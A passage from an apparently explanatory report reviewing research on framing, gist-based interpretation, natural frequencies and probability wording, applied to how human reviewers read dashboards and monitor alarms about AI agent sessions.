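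Mandel's account therefore probably explains some people's choices but not the effect as a whole. Its best evidence is the result from the version that states what happens to all 600 people, which prospect theory does not obviously explain. Fuzzy-trace theory can perhaps accommodate this result, because "200 saved and 400 not saved" states both a gain and a loss. But the "at least" reading does not clearly explain why deleting the non-zero part of a gamble should strengthen the framing effect.

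Mandel's results are useful to someone writing a status report, whichever theory is right. A reader who sees "The agent changed 200 records" may think that 200 is a minimum. "The agent changed 200 of the 600 records and left the other 400 alone" is longer but harder to misread.

### Do experts rely more on gist?

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts, surprisingly, that if people come to rely more on gist as they learn, adults will show larger framing effects than children, and experts perhaps larger ones than novices. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* (Reyna and Ellis, 1994) found the predicted difference with age. Younger children responded to differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while older children showed one.

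The best-known evidence on experts comes from US intelligence agents. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) gave 36 agents, 63 college students and 54 college-educated adults 30 risky choices, worded both as gains and as losses (group sizes from Jarrett, 2013, *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*). The agents were more susceptible to framing than the students, and more confident in their decisions. The other adults were generally about as susceptible as the students and less so than the agents. When the researchers changed the problems in a way derived from fuzzy-trace theory, the students looked as biased as the agents.

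This last result suggests that the groups differed in how they read the problems rather than in how well they could reason. But 36 agents is a small group, and they may have differed from the students in many ways besides experience.

A larger study did not find that experts were more susceptible. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, compared 259 certified public accountants with 648 students. Each person answered one problem about a disease and one about business, one of them worded as a gain and the other as a loss. The share choosing the gamble was:

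| Group | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 34.9 points |
| Accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 35.9 points |

The accountants took more risks overall, but the wording affected them about as much as it affected students. They were no less affected on business problems, which should have been familiar to them. So expertise neither removed nor increased the framing effect here.

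Carelessness does not explain the difference between the two wordings well. Participants also took a three-question test in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. The difference was about 19 points among students who got none right and about 44 points among those who got all three right. Among accountants, the difference showed no steady pattern across test scores.

The same study has evidence that people use exact numbers as well as gist. Participants chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The categorical gist favours the certain million, as it favours the sure option in the disease problem, but the gamble is worth $1.39 million on average. About 55% of each group took it, far more than gambled in the gain problems, where both options were worth the same on average. Gist seems to have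 most influence when the numbers don't strongly favour either option.

Participants then chose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. (Half of them saw the two choices in the opposite order.) Both options can now leave them with nothing, so "some or none" no longer distinguishes them. "More or less" does, because $5 million is clearly more than $1 million and 10% looks much like 11%. Among students, 90% took the riskier option, as did 85% of accountants. Someone who follows the standard theory of rational choice would answer both questions the same way, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each.

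Relying on gist can produce framing effects, which break a rational norm. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* cautions that breaking such a norm in a contrived experiment does not show that people will do badly in their natural environment. *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk* (Reyna and Lloyd, 2006) gives some support to this. Students and physicians with different amounts of relevant knowledge judged nine hypothetical patients at three levels of cardiac risk. The more knowledgeable groups told the levels apart better while relying on fewer kinds of information, and they drew sharper all-or-none distinctions between possible decisions. But they made the same errors as students in judging the probability that at least one of two things was true.

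Like Slovic's handicappers, the physicians knew their task well enough to tell what they could ignore. An overseer new to an AI system lacks that knowledge, so a designer can't assume she will get the same gist from a screen of figures as an expert would.

### Interpretation and explanation

Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367), applies fuzzy-trace theory to the output of AI systems. It distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same thing. An explanation describes how a system produced an output, and an interpretation describes what the output means for a person's decision, given the system's purpose and the person's goals.

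In his simplest example, a "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In another example, a model estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial infection, and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, the weight the model gives each one and the sum that leads to the estimate. The doctor would learn from an interpretation that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria.

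Broniatowski argues that interpretable systems should give "no more detail than necessary to make a consequential decision". This is close to the condition that a coarse summary loses nothing as long as it distinguishes the states that call for different actions. Fuzzy-trace theory adds that the reader must also understand what the distinction means. A warning light that comes on at the right times is of little use to a driver who doesn't know that it means the car needs a mechanic.

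The rule also implies that different people need different amounts of detail. The mechanic has to decide which part to repair, so she needs the diagnostic code that the driver can do without. Broniatowski similarly expects that developers need explanations to find faults, but that the same explanations would probably confuse users who know the subject but not machine learning. This is a prediction from the theory and has to be tested in experiments with automated tools.

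Some numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the system works. Broniatowski imagines several models that classify online behaviour as malicious or harmless. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. A computer scientist who knows that the two classes are equally common would see that the first is hardly better than a coin toss, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if someone reversed all its answers.

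Choosing an interpretation also means making a judgment for the reader. Broniatowski's imagined system describes the likelihood that antibiotics would help as "virtually nil", although one patient in 20, or even one in ten, may have a bacterial infection. He notes that an expert might still prescribe antibiotics to an especially vulnerable patient. The approver in the production-data example should refuse an action if the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a display labeled every risk up to 10% "virtually nil", she would approve some actions she should block.

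### When the gist is wrong

A reader who relies on the wrong category can reach a badly mistaken conclusion even if every detail is accurate. Broniatowski illustrates this with the 2002 US assessment of Iraq's weapons. In 2001, intelligence agencies had learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes were 81 mm wide, and Iraq was not allowed to import tubes of that alloy wider than 75 mm because they could have nuclear uses. A centrifuge analyst at the CIA concluded that the tubes had little use except for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought this use "credible but unlikely" and considered it more likely that the tubes were for rockets.

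In tests, the tubes failed at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute, and a working centrifuge would run at about 90,000. The Department of Energy's engineers concluded that the tubes were not strong enough, because a centrifuge has to keep running at that speed. Broniatowski quotes a comparison with a car, whose engine may briefly reach 6,500 revolutions per minute but could not keep that up on a drive across the country. Someone who only compared the figures would conclude that the tubes were strong enough.

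Fuzzy-trace theory may explain why the CIA's view was more persuasive. The CIA put the tubes in one category, while the Department of Energy ranked two possibilities. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency found the CIA's presentation very compelling. Another, simpler explanation is that few people saw the Department of Energy's assessments. The Director of Central Intelligence did not know every agency's view until September 2002, so before then he could have given the president only the CIA's. The case therefore illustrates the theory but does not test it.

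A correct gist can also group different cases together. When experts disagree, Broniatowski recommends looking for a broader gist that covers their views, and a team at the Department of Energy did conclude that both uses of the tubes were plausible. But "some chance of a nuclear use" is true whether that use is unlikely or probable, and a president deciding whether to go to war would want to know which. Broniatowski therefore advises communicators to give the more precise estimate along with the category.

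In the database example, "some customers were mixed up" would describe both one married couple who now share a loyalty card and 60 pairs of people who can see each other's payment details. A manager might leave the first until Monday but would have to deal with the second at once. A reviewer who checks the log can catch a wrong category, such as "no customers were mixed up", but she would find that "some customers were mixed up" is true in both cases.

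## Do overseers judge better when told what an output means?

Fuzzy-trace theory implies that people will use an automated tool better if it tells them what its numbers mean for their decision. Two experiments have tested this. One added an explanation of what a tool's statistics meant, and the other summarised people's notes in two styles. The results mildly support the theory but give no reason to remove the details.

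### A tool for spotting coordinated campaigns

Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, used a website called Information Tracer, which tracks how a web link spreads on social media. Its purpose is to help people recognise coordinated misinformation campaigns, in which organisers plan the spread of misleading material and often use automated accounts to make it look popular. The tool leaves the verdict to the user. For each link it gives three statistics, with averages for comparison:

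- the breakout score, which is roughly the number of other platforms the link has spread to
- the average number of tweets per user who shared it
- the share of those tweets that came from the most active 10% of users

The 205 participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. All of them had a tutorial on how the tool works and calculates the numbers. A randomly chosen group also had a second tutorial, "The Bottom Line", on what the numbers mean. The first tutorial explained, for example, that a link "breaks out" on a platform once it has more than 100 interactions there. The second explained that most links have a breakout score of 1 or lower, and that a high score might be a sign of a campaign because an article on more platforms can reach more people.

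Each participant then judged one of three links. All three led to articles with false claims about COVID-19, so participants had to judge only whether someone had coordinated the spread.

| Link | Breakout score | Tweets per user | Share from top 10% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1.00 | 11.1% |
| Ambiguous | 3 | 1.08 | 16.8% |
| Coordinated | 2 | 1.11 | 19.5% |

The coordinated link was above average on all three measures, and the clean link was above average on none. The ambiguous link was well above average only on the breakout score.

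Participants rated the link on a scale from −3 (no sign of a campaign) to +3 (clearly a campaign). These are the average ratings, calculated from the published regression:

| Link | First tutorial only | Both tutorials | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.86 | −1.43 | −0.57 |
| Ambiguous | 0.01 | 0.44 | +0.43 |
| Coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 | +0.44 |

The second tutorial had no main effect on suspicion (F(1,199) = 0.35, p = 0.55), but its effect depended on the link (interaction F(2,199) = 3.74, p = 0.03). The gap in ratings between the clean link and each of the others grew by about one point, roughly doubling. A general warning would probably do less good, because it might raise all three ratings and so produce more false alarms along with more hits.

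The effect was small, though. The interaction explained about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of any single link.

### The ambiguous link

People who had both tutorials rated the ambiguous link almost as high as the coordinated one, although two of the ambiguous link's three statistics were unremarkable. Gleaves and Broniatowski see this as support for fuzzy-trace theory. People who ask only whether there is any sign of a campaign would put both links in the same category.

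The second tutorial did not cause this confusion, since the two ratings were also about 0.15 points apart among people who never saw it. Learning what the numbers meant helped people tell the clean link from the other two, but not those two from each other. Even with both tutorials, the coordinated link averaged only 0.60 out of 3, so it would be just as accurate to say that people treated it as ambiguous.

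The tutorial's wording is another possible explanation. It listed a high breakout score as a warning sign, and the ambiguous link had the highest score of the three. It didn't explain what to conclude when only one sign is present. A tutorial that covered this case might have made the two links easier to tell apart.

As with any coarse category, confusing the two links matters only if a moderator would handle them differently, for example by deleting coordinated links but leaving doubtful ones alone.

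### What the second tutorial added

The people with both tutorials had more information than the others, not just the same information in a more meaningful form. According to Gleaves and Broniatowski, the first tutorial gave no guidance on how to reach a judgment. The second told people which values were suspicious. Because it is often hard to establish who is behind a link's spread, the researchers had used the same three statistics to classify the links, so the second tutorial in effect showed people how their answers would be marked.

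This is still useful to know, because someone who can't tell whether a high number is good or bad will not get much from a dashboard, and a few sentences can fix that. But the experiment can't show that gist works better than detail, because nobody received the gist alone. Even "The Bottom Line" included figures, describing 18% of tweets from the top tenth of users as about average and 33% as much higher.

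The researchers also could not measure how long people spent actively reading. People given the second tutorial had more to read and may have thought about the statistics for longer, which could account for some of the difference.

### Numeracy and the feeling of understanding

More numerate participants were much better at reporting the tool's figures correctly (a correlation of 0.69), but Gleaves and Broniatowski found no significant relationship between numeracy and how people rated the links. The effect of the second tutorial remained after they accounted for whether people had reported the figures correctly. People could therefore read a number accurately without understanding what it meant, as the theory predicts.

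Numeracy may have helped indirectly. People who were more numerate, or more confident in their maths ability, found the output easier to understand, and people who found it easier were better at telling the clean link from the other two. The researchers added this last analysis after seeing their main results, and it is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between tutorials.

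Participants who claimed more experience with data science tended to be less numerate (a correlation of −0.56) and made more mistakes in reporting the figures, yet rated their own mathematical ability higher. Some online workers may have exaggerated their experience. Even so, a company that picks overseers by asking how much they know about data might choose less numerate people.

In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, an earlier pilot with 43 users of machine-learning tools, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) found that making sense of an output and being able to explain how the system produced it were separate experiences, only modestly correlated (0.33). Broniatowski calls these interpretation and explanation. In the Information Tracer experiment, ratings of the two were much more strongly correlated (0.74), so users may not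 separate them as cleanly as the theory does. The second tutorial improved people's judgments but did not significantly raise either rating, so designers who only ask users whether a display makes sense could miss an improvement.

### Summaries during a search for evidence

Overseers also have to decide when they have seen enough, since a reviewer looking into a suspicious run can always open one more file. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, studied this kind of search with SERA, an assistant built on a language model. Participants chose between two options, such as two flats, after clicking to reveal facts one at a time. They could write down the facts that seemed important. One group could ask SERA for gist summaries of their notes, another could ask for verbatim summaries that kept the specifics, and a third had no assistant.

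Each participant met three information environments, which differed in the order of the facts:

- Declining: the most important facts come first, so it is safe to stop once new facts matter little.
- Local peak: moderately important facts come first, then minor ones, then the most important. Anyone who stops at the first lull misses the best evidence.
- Random: nothing seen so far indicates whether the next fact will matter.

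Quan and Chin ran two studies with 54 people each. The first used realistic choices about flats, shares and medicines. The second used invented options, including trips for space tourists, so that people could not rely on what they already knew. In the second study, each fact reduced a participant's score by 3 points, and choosing the better option added 50. The better option was the one with the higher total after weighting each fact by its importance.

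In both studies people chose more accurately with SERA than without it, mainly when the facts came in random order. Gist and verbatim summaries did about equally well overall. The first study found no significant difference in accuracy between them. In the second, gist did better only when the facts came in random order (p < 0.05). Since the overall averages were nearly equal, gist must have done slightly worse than verbatim in the other two orders combined. Gist's advantage in random order rests on 36 choices, one by each person in two groups of 18.

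People with gist summaries were also more confident in their information, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. That is a doubtful benefit, because Quan and Chin found that more confident participants earned fewer points (a correlation of −0.42).

### Did gist help people stop at the right time?

Quan and Chin associate gist summaries with less "oversampling", or searching on after further facts have stopped being useful, but none of the differences in stopping was statistically significant. The largest was in the local-peak order in the first study, where 80% of the verbatim group searched too long and 32% of the gist group stopped within the best range. That comparison included only 37 people, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). In the second study, seven of the 18 people with gist summaries stopped within the best range in the declining order, compared with six of the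 18 with verbatim summaries. In the local-peak order, nine people in each group did.

The researchers could not define a best range for the random order, the one environment where gist improved accuracy, so they could not measure whether gist also helped people stop.

Both versions of the assistant made people search more. In the second study, people with SERA looked at about nine more facts than people without it. Each fact took 3 points off their score, so they lost about 28 points by searching more, while the estimated gain in accuracy added only about 9, leaving aside a bonus for identifying the most important facts. A reviewer whose time is valuable might be better off without such an assistant, unless a wrong decision matters far more than it did in this game.

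The gist and verbatim summaries differed in content as well as style. In an example from the first study, a participant had noted that one flat was 20 minutes from the university by car, 40 by bicycle and an hour by shuttle bus. The gist summary reduced this to "varied commute times", and the supposedly verbatim one to "varying commute times". The verbatim summary also left out the other flat's secure entry and cameras, which the gist summary mentioned as "security features", although safety was one of the task's three priorities. If the language model often dropped different facts from the two kinds of summary, their content rather than their format could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

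### Does a shorter account of the AI's reasoning help?

Other recent experiments have varied how much of an AI's reasoning people see. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered most for the right answer and which they knew the AI did not have. They decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

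| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra information | Accuracy gained from extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing any reasoning made people defer to the AI more and use their own knowledge less. The length of the reasoning made no difference to how often they agreed with the AI. This null result is weaker evidence about gist than about the amount of text, because the brief version was the first of the three lines of reasoning in the extensive version. It was shorter but didn't state what the recommendation meant any more directly. A gist for this task might have been "this recommendation ignores personality fit", repeated beside each recommendation.

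*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared showing people a language model's full reasoning with showing them a summary of it. School leavers judged the model's answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. Those shown the full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, while those shown the summary accepted 66% and 51%. Each group had 25 people, too few to tell differences of this size from chance. As in the hiring experiment, the summary restated the reasoning without explaining what it meant for people's decision.

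Interviews with professionals provide some evidence, though they did not compare gist with detail. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* looked at radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. An explanation tied to individual lesions helped them find mistakes about those lesions, but did not help them judge the logic of the overall classification. They trusted the most in-depth explanation most, but it also took them the most effort to understand.

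### How close are these tasks to oversight?

In the Information Tracer and SERA experiments, people used a tool to judge a link or a choice between two options. Nobody asked them to notice when the tool was wrong, which is an overseer's main job. A tutorial on what a high score means could make such errors harder to notice if it leads people to trust a miscalculated score.

Problems were also far more common than they usually are in oversight. Two of the three links had at least one warning sign, which makes it harder to see the harm in confusing ambiguous cases with bad ones. When harmful sessions are rare, an overseer who also stops every ambiguous session could end up stopping mostly harmless work.

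The participants were mostly online workers and people recruited through a university, and they made one to three decisions with an unfamiliar tool. Someone who reviews agent sessions every day will learn what a normal score looks like without a tutorial, so a written explanation of meaning probably helps most in the first weeks of the job or after the system changes. Adding one to the figures takes little effort, and the Information Tracer results suggest that it should also cover what to do when the signs disagree. These experiments did not test whether an explanation could replace the figures. A fair test would give working reviewers a long series of mostly harmless cases, including some where the tool is wrong, with the figures alone, the meaning alone or both.

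## How should error rates and risks be written?

Even when an overseer knows what a number is for, the way someone has written it can change what she does. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor, which is a program that checks sessions and raises alarms, flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the harmless sessions. A designer could give a reviewer these facts in two ways:

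| Conditional probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of sessions are harmful | 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful |
| If a session is harmful, the chance of a flag is 90% | The monitor flags 9 of these 10 |
| If a session is harmless, the chance of a flag is 1% | It also flags about 100 of the other 9,990 |

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing if another is true. Natural frequencies are counts that all come from one population. A reviewer who opens a flagged session wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. The counts show that the monitor flags about 109 sessions and that 9 of them are harmful, or roughly 8%. To get the same answer from the probabilities, she needs Bayes' rule:

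(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

The overseer who flagged freely among 1,010 sessions was right in 9 of her 109 flags. The monitor's false alarm rate is a tenth of hers, but harm is also ten times rarer in the sessions it checks, so the same share of its flags are correct.

A reviewer who takes the 90% as her answer overestimates the danger by a factor of about eleven, and this can change her decision. The approver in the production-data example, whose threshold for blocking is about 9%, would block at 90% and approve at 8%.

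The monitor can have a false alarm rate of 1% even though 92% of its alarms are false, because the vendor's 1% is a share of harmless sessions and the reviewer's 92% is a share of alarms. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because readers can't tell which people the 10% refers to. Similarly, "Error rate: 1%" on a dashboard leaves out what the 1% is a share of.

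### What physicians make of a positive test

Doctors face the same problem as reviewers whenever a test for a rare disease comes back positive. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes an experiment with 48 German physicians who had practised for 14 years on average. Each worked through four realistic problems, such as how likely breast cancer is after a positive mammogram. Two problems presented the information as probabilities and two as natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct if it was within five percentage points of the right one and the physician's notes or comments showed sound reasoning.

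The physicians solved 10% of the problems written with probabilities and 46% of those written with natural frequencies. They also spent 25% longer on the probability problems. One, a clinic director, added the hit rate to the false alarm rate on the mammogram problem and got 90%. When he reached a problem written with natural frequencies, he said "But that's so easy" and solved it.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer could often reconstruct how the physicians reached their wrong answers. The table shows four of these shortcuts, with the answer each would give for the flagged session:

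| Method | Answer for the flagged session | Uses with probabilities (of 96) | Uses with natural frequencies (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 8.3% | 10 | 44 |
| Hit rate alone | 90% | 18 | 5 |
| Hit rate minus false alarm rate | 89% | 20 | 5 |
| Base rate alone | 0.1% | 1 | 15 |
| Share of all cases that test positive | 1.1% | 0 | 9 |

With natural frequencies, wrong answers tended to be too low instead of too high. They were also closer to the right answer, off by 29 percentage points on average instead of 51. But a reviewer who concludes that a flagged session has a 0.1% chance of being harmful will probably ignore it, and if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, that is worse than believing the chance is 90%.

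Mistakes of this kind also occur outside experiments. One of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's team visited 20 German health centres as a client for HIV tests, and asked what a positive result would mean for a man with no known risk factors. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors said he would be 99.9% or 100% certain to have the virus. By the figures of the time, the chance was about 50%, because out of 10,000 such men, one would have the virus and test positive, and one of the others would test positive by mistake.

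The physicians did better than most people do. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which found average success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Counts help a lot, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong.

Risks can also be written as odds. In the alarm example, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 999 before the alarm. The likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, is 90. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the alarm, 90 to 999, which is a probability of about 8.3%. This takes only one multiplication, but *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, found fewer correct answers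 with odds (21.6%) than with natural frequencies (36.2%). The difference was smaller among students who had not seen such problems before, and it was not statistically significant among psychology students.

These experiments tested whether people could work out the answer, but overseers seldom need to, because software can do the arithmetic and put "About 9 in 109 flagged sessions are harmful" beside each alarm. But this figure goes out of date when the base rate changes. If an attack raised the number of harmful sessions from 10 to 100, the same monitor would flag 90 harmful and 99 harmless sessions, and an alarm would mean a 48% chance of harm. The company also has to check a sample of unflagged sessions, or it would never learn about the one harmful session in ten that the monitor misses.

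### Why do counts help?

Brase and Hill (2015) point out in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* that researchers largely agree on how to write problems that people can solve, but not on why those methods work. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer give two reasons why counts help. One is that counts shorten the calculation because they already include the base rate. The other is that human minds may have evolved to handle counts, since people and animals learned from events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages.

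Some of their own results help to separate the two. They also tested a shorter version of the problems, which for the alarm would give only the share of sessions that are both harmful and flagged (0.09%) and the share that are flagged (1.09%). The reader then only has to divide one by the other. The success rates were:

| Group | Probabilities, full version | Probabilities, short version | Natural frequencies, full version | Natural frequencies, short version |
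|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in various fields | 16% | 28% | 46% | 50% |
| Medical students | 18% | 50% | 57% | 68% |

For the medical students, percentages in the short version worked nearly as well as counts in the full one, so most of their gain came from the shorter calculation. The short version helped the other students much less, so the counts themselves seem to matter too. People may have an evolved ability to reason with counts, but whole numbers may instead be more familiar, or counts may make it easier to picture one group inside another.

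Weber and colleagues found that many participants who were given counts turned them back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. They suggest that people may do this out of habit. The finding is evidence against the idea that minds are simply tuned to counts, because people should then use the counts they are given.

Two reviews from the same year seem to disagree about natural frequencies. One concluded that people understand them better than probabilities, and the other that they are not the best format for the benefits and harms of a treatment. Gigerenzer argues in *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) that the conflict comes from different definitions of the term, not from the data. "8 in 100" on its own is only another way to write 8%. In these experiments, readers benefited from a set of counts that showed the 9 as part of the 109 and the 109 as part of the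 10,000. Changing every "%" on a dashboard to "in 100" is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Half of what?

If a vendor announces only a relative change, such as an update that halves a monitor's false alarms, readers can't tell how much it will help reviewers. Halving a 1% false alarm rate cuts the number of flagged sessions they have to read from about 109 to 59 in every 10,000, and raises the share of those that are harmful from 8% to 15%. Halving a 0.01% rate spares them one false alarm every 20,000 sessions. Readers can distinguish these cases if the vendor gives the absolute change, such as "from 100 false alarms to 50 in every 10,000 sessions".

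For example, health organisations told women that breast cancer screening reduces the risk of dying from the disease by 25%. According to Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, this meant that over ten years, 3 in 1,000 women who attended screening would die of breast cancer, compared with 4 in 1,000 who did not.

In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on readers of a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%. The other gave the chance as about 9 in 100 for people who ate more than two portions a week and 19 in 100 for people who ate less than one. Afterwards, 1,093 readers completed a survey.

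Some readers of the 50% version had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were very close to the true figures. But individual readers were typically off by 11 points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower, while the typical reader of the version that gave the absolute figures remembered both exactly. An overseer usually reads a report alone, so the accuracy of the median guess doesn't help her. Readers did not find the story less interesting or harder to follow when it included the absolute figures.

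The format affects professionals' judgments too. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they read about a relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% when they read the same reduction expressed as two percentage points. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* reports a survey of general practitioners in which 68% said they would take medication to halve their risk of dying from heart disease within ten years, but only 18% would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second wording also described survival instead of death, so the absolute figures may not account for the whole difference.

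Giving the starting risk and the relative change isn't enough. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which only 28% of patients could work out the absolute benefit from those two numbers. Relative changes are still useful in oversight. If unauthorised deletions rise from 1 to 10 in a million sessions, they remain very rare, but an engineer can see from the tenfold rise that something in the system has changed. Writing "from 1 to 10 in a million" shows her both the low rate and the size of the increase.

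### Denominators, icons and decimals

If one agent fails in 1 of 25 tasks and another in 1 of 40, the safer agent has the larger denominator, which makes the rates needlessly hard to compare. Written with the same denominator, they are 40 and 25 in 1,000.

The Making Numbers Meaningful project, a systematic review of experiments in which people read health information in different formats, is the largest collection of evidence on such choices. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that a chance written as "1 in X" seems larger or more worrying than the same chance written as a percentage or a rate per 100 or 1,000. Sixteen results showed this effect and six did not.

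The effect may depend on the size of the probability. In one experiment, *From numerical to empathy*, people judged small probabilities to be higher and large ones to be lower when they read them as "1 in X" rather than "X in 100", although both estimates were very imprecise. Pighin et al. (2023) note that researchers have usually shown each person one format and one probability at a time. A dashboard that mixes formats side by side may have other effects, but using one denominator throughout avoids the problem.

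An icon array shows a rate as a grid of small figures, some of them coloured. In the survey *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, people read a grid of 100 human figures correctly more often than any other graphic. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of ways to explain the risk of broken bones, recommends icon arrays because they reduce denominator neglect, the tendency to notice how many people are affected but not out of how many. An array can do this only if it shows the whole group, and Ancker and colleagues found that showing only the affected people changes how likely an event seems. For the monitor, a designer should draw all 109 alarms with 9 in colour, not 9 red figures alone. Movement or interactive controls may add little, and a commentary from the same project is titled *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating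 probability*.

Extra decimals make a figure harder to remember. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study of cancer risk by Witteman and colleagues. People remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each added decimal, up to three. Decimals can also suggest more precision than the data have. The monitor's 9 in 109 is 8.257%, but if it had caught one fewer harmful session, the figure would have been 7.4%.

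The strength of the evidence varies a lot from one format to another:

| Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| "1 in X" seems larger or more worrying than other formats | Strong |
| A percentage and a rate per 100 or 1,000 seem equally large | Strong |
| People calculate better when denominators match | Moderate to strong |
| More decimals make a risk more worrying | Weak (one result) |
| Text and tables make a risk seem equally large | Weak |
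| People prefer words, numbers or graphics | Weak |

Most of the evidence on whether people can recall, compare or calculate with a single probability is weak or insufficient, mainly because the experiments differ too much to combine. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), who led the review of these experiments, conclude in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that no format is best for everything. For example, relative changes have more influence on what people intend to do, while absolute figures help them calculate. A designer must therefore first decide whether a display should help an overseer remember a risk, compare two risks or act. The review left out studies of professionals, so its results may not apply to people who read the same kind of number every day.

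### What does "likely" mean?

Many reports describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

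Defining probability terms doesn't solve the problem if readers don't use the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In a study published in 2014 by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions were. The estimates came closer to the intended meaning when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the term.

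Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomised trials and found that people who read about side effects in words thought them more probable than people who read numbers. Readers may treat any verbal probability as fairly uncertain, which would explain why they take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "rare" to mean a higher one.

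An incident report that calls further data loss "unlikely" could alarm one manager and reassure another. "Unlikely (about 5%)" is hardly longer, and even a manager who later remembers only the word will have seen the number.

### What coarse categories cost

Words, colours and labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" also discard information. Friedman and colleagues measured how much, using 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of a broad category and checked how much less accurate the forecasts became.

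They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event occurs and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

With three equal bins, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. A forecaster who says 95% and is right 95% of the time has an average score of 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025, or 0.0475. Rounding raises it to about 0.061, which is 29% worse. For forecasters whose probabilities are accurate, rounding by a distance *d* always adds *d*² to the average score, so small roundings matter far less than large ones. Writing 8% instead of 8.257% adds less than 0.00001.

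The average losses in the real forecasts were:

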